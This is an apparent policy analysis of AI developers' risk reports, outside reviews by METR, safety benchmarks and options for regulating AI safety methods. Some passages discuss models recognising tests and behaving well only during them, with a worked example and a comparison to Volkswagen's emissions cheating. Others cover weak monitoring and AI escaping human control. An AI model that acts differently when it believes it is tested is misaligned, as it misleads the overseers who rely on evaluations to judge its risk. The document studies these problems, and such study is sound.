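In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed this section and found that the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later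 evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

The second full report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had *saturated*, meaning the models did too well for the tests to be informative. Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low" but with less confidence. It raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models would pursue harmful aims of their own, from "very low" to "low".

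With the tests saturated, much depended on an estimate of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of the report put the speedup at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

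The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter for safety. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, there would be about a 46 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. A threshold is meant to settle a decision without argument, but here the company and its reviewer could have almost the same estimate and reach different conclusions. The four-fifths rule has the same weakness when a ratio is close to 0.8.

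The section on misalignment had deeper problems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material left out of the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

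The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. But the reasoning matters more than the shared conclusion, because if the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, even if the developer follows its framework perfectly.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its newer models showed more signs of doing this than an earlier model. Suppose a model would act improperly in 20 of every 1,000 real tasks, but it recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in all of those. A tester will find only about 4 improper actions per 1,000 tests. Running ten times as many tests would make the measured rate more precise, but it would still be about a fifth of the real one.

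A developer can complete its framework or report despite these problems, and a regulator who checks only for the required sections would still see a test, a threshold and a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does disclose some of the company's doubts, however. It lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and its higher rating for misalignment suggests that Anthropic was doing more than completing the required sections.

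In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that it is too early to build a system around verifying companies' claims. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that most company claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators propose their own hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible. An audit that checked a company only against its own framework would miss any danger the framework left out.

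### Revised frameworks and outside assessors

Developers have changed their frameworks often, which is strong evidence against lock-in. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 and replaced its four levels with two. Anthropic is on the third major version of its RSP, and its August report describes new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Developers made these changes without having to retrain an industry or wait for a standards committee.

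But when a policy is easy to revise, it is also easy to weaken. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin criticised the third version of the RSP for dropping Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also objected that Anthropic had created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

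SB 53 may encourage this separation. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so each ambitious promise adds legal risk. A cautious lawyer will want the framework to promise only what the law requires and leave the rest to a voluntary policy. The company can then experiment in the voluntary policy without risking a fine, but the state can enforce only the legal minimum. The vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model would also stop at the minimum.

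Outside assessors could make up for some of this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Jurkovic and colleagues had written their review under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though it never did. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't block METR's reports but can require it to remove certain kinds of information, and METR can say publicly whether the removals were justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with several embedded assessors.

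Unlike the framework format, these arrangements let an assessor read internal documents and question staff, so the assessor doesn't have to rely on the tests the company chose to report. According to Uuk, the Commission has itself questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how recent safety incidents changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

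Giving assessors more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe some of what was missing. Cotra notes that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly through public reports, which already contain too little detail for others to copy that work. If a better way to measure risk appears only in the redacted pages, other developers will have little choice but to keep using the tests they have.

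## When compliance rules displace better methods

Developers can rewrite a safety framework whenever they like, so lock-in is unlikely. Compliance work could still crowd out better safety work, because every company has limited money, staff and attention. Critics make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: compliance takes resources from other safety work, it steers research towards whatever is easy to measure, and it removes the legal reward for doing better than a rule requires.

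### Money and staff

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies in the United States. Three complained that much of their team's work had moved to legal compliance, leaving too little work on problems such as explaining decisions to users. One said the team was now doing the right thing for the company, and "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

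The same interviews contain evidence for the opposite view. Legal risk was the most effective argument for getting product teams to act, and some companies had created whole teams because of legislation. One of the three people who complained about compliance, a manager who worked mainly on fairness, said that without legal risk there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if it would seriously hurt the product.

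Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, followed a startup with about ten developers as it prepared for the EU's AI Act. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer. Eight colleagues spent 90 minutes discussing 14 of the Act's requirements, and seven agreed afterwards that such requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. They thought the technical documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance. They were much keener on the logging requirement, because they already wanted records to help them trace errors, and one program served both purposes. Eight people at one startup can't represent an industry, and compliance work that takes time from product quality may not take time from safety.

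Across the industry, product development seems to take far more resources from safety work than compliance does. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners used regulation to get money and staff for this work, and the prospect of a law led some companies to write policies and create jobs. Most of this evidence comes from interviews. Only two of the papers reported controlled experiments, and most did not focus on generative AI.

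Whether compliance displaces safety work probably depends on how much of that work a company was already doing. Suppose a law leads every company to employ four people who spend three-quarters of their time on forms and the rest on testing. A company that had nobody doing this work gains the equivalent of one full-time tester, while a company that had three full-time testers, and complies by reassigning them and hiring one more person, loses the equivalent of two. The three people who complained to Ahlawat and colleagues worked at companies with existing ethics teams, but many companies have much less safety work to displace.

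Mueller and Yoo make a related point in defence of voluntary standards, using the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana fallacy" of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. The fair comparison is with what companies would otherwise have done. Nobody seems to have measured this directly by recording the hours the same companies spent on testing before and after a rule took effect. The EU's duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so researchers still have a year to collect figures from before they take effect.

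### Measurable targets

Auditors have many more tools for evaluating an AI system than for finding out whom it has harmed. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, classified 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who build or use them. Nearly half of the tools helped people set standards, complete checklists or write documentation, and about 30 percent measured performance. Fewer than 50 helped auditors discover harms, for example by collecting reports from the public. Only two helped auditors communicate results to a wider audience.

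A count of tools can mislead, since one good complaints database may be as useful as fifty checklists. Auditors also borrow software made for other purposes, such as Selenium, a free program that automates a web browser and can imitate an ordinary user. Some interviewees wanted more standard templates because many companies don't know where to start.

Still, easy measures can change what developers do. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research in which developers altered their systems to fit the metrics in a fairness toolkit. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then justified their model with the ones they picked.

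Some popular safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the weighted average that best separated the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For *n* models with no ties, this rank correlation is

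1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

If the capability and safety rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A correlation near zero means capability is a poor predictor of the safety score, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
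|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

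If a regulator asked for a TruthfulQA score, a developer could improve it by releasing a larger model, which it probably planned to do anyway. A good sycophancy score would take extra work. Two halves of one benchmark can also differ in this way. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In one half, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a biased model may answer with a stereotype. In the other half, which serves as a comparison, the text contains the answer. Scores on this second half correlated with capability at 0.77, and Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting them as a safety result.

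A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because people benefit when a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers. The models Ren and colleagues tested are also old now, and the correlations might be different for newer ones.

The bigger problem for the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose models may be what public benchmarks leave out. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the Code's risk categories and found almost none that dealt with loss of control over AI systems. It concluded that public benchmarks alone could not provide the evidence the Code requires. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public website that sorts benchmark results by risk category and shows the sources behind each score. The website should make gaps easier to see, but developers may also start working to improve the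 scores it displays. Developers and outside evaluators also run private tests, so testing as a whole may have smaller gaps than public benchmarks do.

This preference for easy measurement predates compliance rules. Researchers wanted scores they could compare, so they built many of these benchmarks before any law required them. A law that names a benchmark could strengthen the preference, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing what researchers worked on before and after such a law.

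### Legal credit for doing better

Courts have had few chances to judge AI safety methods, so there is little direct evidence about whether compliance removes the legal incentive to use better ones. The industry professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) expected companies to do the bare minimum the law required, and said that bonuses often depended on objectives such as getting systems certified. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a responsible AI (RAI) team that filled in its assessment templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it complied. These people had little reason to look for a better test, but they might not have looked for one even without the rule.

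Deng and colleagues suspect that AI companies may be starting to repeat the history of American employment law, in which judges increasingly accepted employers' own procedures as evidence of fairness. Their review does not measure how often this happens.

Power stations provide a better test of the idea. From the late 1970s, US rules effectively required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed up to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Operators gained nothing by removing more. A 1990 law instead made power stations hold an allowance for every ton they emitted, and let them sell spare allowances. Popp (2003) compared patents with the performance of scrubbers in use. Inventors produced more patents under the older rules, but their inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run without increasing the share of sulphur dioxide they removed. After 1990, new inventions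 also increased that share.

Innovation continued under the older rules, but they directed it towards meeting the same requirement at lower cost. AI vendors could respond to a fixed bias test in the same way, by making the test cheaper instead of finding more bias.

Companies also have reasons beyond the law to do better. Deng and colleagues report that work on explaining AI decisions gained support when customers asked for it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams had more power during a public crisis, and that an emergency fix could grow into a lasting project.

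### When rules prompt innovation

In 1991 the business economist Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive by pushing them to find better ways of working. The OECD distinguishes a weak version of this *Porter hypothesis*, in which regulation increases innovation, from a strong version, in which it also raises productivity. The OECD calls the evidence inconclusive.

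In an early test of the weak version, the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their pollution-control spending had to rise, but there was little sign that they obtained more patents. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined 103 publications on the strong version and found that positive effects were more likely in studies of whole regions or countries than in studies of single firms or industries. A country can gain even if many of its firms lose, because better firms may replace them. Later research on environmental technology has been more favourable to the weak version, particularly for rules that let companies choose how to comply.

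The effect may also depend on how uncertain a market is. In *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017) used a German survey of companies to study innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a company gets for its money. In markets with little uncertainty, formal standards made innovation less efficient and regulation made it more efficient. In highly uncertain markets, the effects were reversed. One plausible explanation is that established firms can use standards against their rivals once a market has settled, while regulators know too little about a new market to write good rules.

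AI is surely an uncertain market, so this result favours standards over detailed regulation for now. But the survey covered German companies in general, and efficient innovation is not necessarily safe. The EU's harmonised standards also have features of both standards and regulation, because they are voluntary but companies get legal credit for following them. In a review for the British foundation Nesta, Blind writes that standards promote innovation only under certain conditions, such as an open process for writing them, and that few studies have measured the effect.

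A weak early standard can also make it easier to adopt a better one. An employer that calculates impact ratios for New York City already has someone responsible for bias, a budget for audits and a list of applicants by sex and race, all of which a better test could use. At the startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, security certification already covered much of what the AI Act requires on cybersecurity.

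This works only if the early standard produces something the later one can use. A regulator that doubts its first measure should therefore require companies to keep the underlying data, subject to privacy limits, even if it asks them to report only one number.

### Performance targets

Audit rights and easier switching between vendors could make companies more careful under any rule, but they don't make the methods in the rule easier to replace. Methods set by detailed technical rules are especially hard to replace. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of INSPIRE, a 2007 EU law on sharing environmental data. Its specifications suited fixed datasets but worked poorly with the real-time sensors that came later, so the Netherlands had to develop costly software to connect its air-quality monitoring systems.

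A *performance target* avoids this by specifying a result and letting companies choose how to achieve it, as the 1990 sulphur dioxide law did. The main cost is measurement. That law required instruments in power-station chimneys to record emissions continuously. A similar rule for hiring software might limit how often a program changes its answer when only the applicant's sex changes. The regulator would have to pay for secret test cases and replace them regularly to keep vendors from training their programs on them.

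Companies can also cheat on the measurement. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model that recognises safety tests could produce equally misleading results without anyone programming it to. A target is also of little use for a catastrophe that should never happen, because a regulator can't wait to measure how often it occurs.

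### Clauses that accept equivalent methods

An *equivalence clause* keeps the prescribed method but gives the same legal credit to any other method that works at least as well. Since 2022, the payment card industry's security standard has let companies replace many of its prescribed controls with their own, provided the replacements meet the stated objective. The company must document its method and analyse the risks, and its assessor must design new tests. This option keeps the standard open to new ideas but mostly suits companies with experienced security staff.

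The first company to use a new method bears most of the cost, while its competitors can later copy its argument for the method. A regulator could make this fairer by assessing the method once, at public expense, and publishing the decision for everyone to use.

The regulator also has to decide what "equivalent" means. Suppose it plants one known bias in each of 100 copies of a hiring program. If the established test finds 60 of them and a new test finds 80, the new test should qualify. But if all 100 biases are the kind the established test is designed to detect, a test that finds a different and more harmful kind may score only 20. The clause would then keep the old definition of bias in place while appearing to allow new methods. To avoid this, the regulator should base the planted biases on evidence of real harm, such as complaints and court cases.

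### "State of the art" wording

Legislators can also require companies to keep up with the *state of the art* without defining it. The GDPR requires organisations to take it into account when they protect personal data. In 2018 a German data protection authority fined the chat site Knuddels €20,000 under this part of the law for storing passwords as readable text. The GDPR has no specific rule on password storage, but security professionals had long agreed that sites should not store passwords this way.

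The wording works less well where experts disagree, as they do about how to measure bias. Companies can't be sure what a regulator will accept, and both sides need specialists to argue about it. A small company with no specialists will probably look for the handiest template. The German IT security association TeleTrusT publishes a handbook on which security measures count as state of the art. The handbook is useful while it is current, but if TeleTrusT stops revising it, companies may keep following an old edition and believe they are up to date.

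The startup in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study had the opposite problem. The AI Act allows small companies to use a simplified form for technical documentation, but the Commission had not published one, so the staff did not know whether to write full documentation immediately or wait.

A regulator can reduce both problems by naming a source and requiring companies to follow its latest version. A rule that referred to NIST's current guidance, for example, would have incorporated the 2017 reversal on passwords. But whoever maintains the source can then change companies' duties without a legislative vote.

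### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

When approval for an old method has an expiry date, its defenders have to argue for keeping it. CEN and CENELEC's technical specifications expire this way, as do exemptions from the EU's ban on lead and other hazardous substances in electronics. The EU grants an exemption where manufacturers have no workable substitute. For most products it lasts up to five years, and companies must apply to renew it at least 18 months before it ends. Manufacturers have to gather technical evidence for each renewal, and officials have to assess it, even if nothing has changed.

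An exemption also stays valid while the Commission considers a renewal. Several exemptions for lead that were due to end in July 2021 were still in force four years later because the Commission had not decided. Without this extension, a useful rule could lapse just because officials were busy. A sensible compromise for an AI test might be to extend its special legal status once, for a short fixed period, and then withdraw that status while still allowing companies to use the test.

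A *scheduled review* is gentler, because the old rule stays in force unless somebody changes it. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality limits every five years, with advice from independent scientists. These reviews take a lot of staff time, and the agency has often missed the deadline. It set a limit for lead in the air in 1978 and did not revise it until 2008, when it cut the limit to a tenth of the old one after campaigners sued and a court ordered a review. A review date is therefore much more useful if somebody outside the agency can enforce it.

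Tools with replaceable parts make it easier to act on a review. Faveri and colleagues describe NanoDefine, a European project that built software to help companies decide whether a material counts as a nanomaterial. Its developers expected both the test methods and the legal definition to change, so they made the software easy to update. The software was able to accommodate the European Commission's revised definition.

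### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a larger change, in which a government would set the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents for self-driving cars, and require companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete for customers, and the government would audit them against the outcome. A regulator that found a better bias test could adopt it without waiting for a legislature or standards committee. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to invest in new technology, such as software that automatically checks samples of a bank's transactions.

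Legal services in England and Wales already have a limited form of competition between regulators. Some firms that handle house sales can choose between a regulator for solicitors and one for licensed conveyancers, and a public board oversees both. In AI, governments would need enough expertise to judge the regulators, and acquiring it might cost nearly as much as regulating companies directly. A specialised field might also have too few regulators for real competition.

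The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. TRUSTe outlasted its stricter rival in privacy seals, and a similar problem arose on a much larger scale with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government recognised the leading agencies, but the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Many of the securities that received top ratings later collapsed.

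Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would license the regulators and check their results. They accept that this won't suit every situation. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system might well regulate, but the proposal deserves to be judged on its merits. It seems most promising for frequent, measurable harms such as payment fraud, where a government could quickly see that a regulator was failing. For loss of control, a lenient regulator and a strict one might both report no catastrophes for years, and companies would have little reason to pay more for the strict one.
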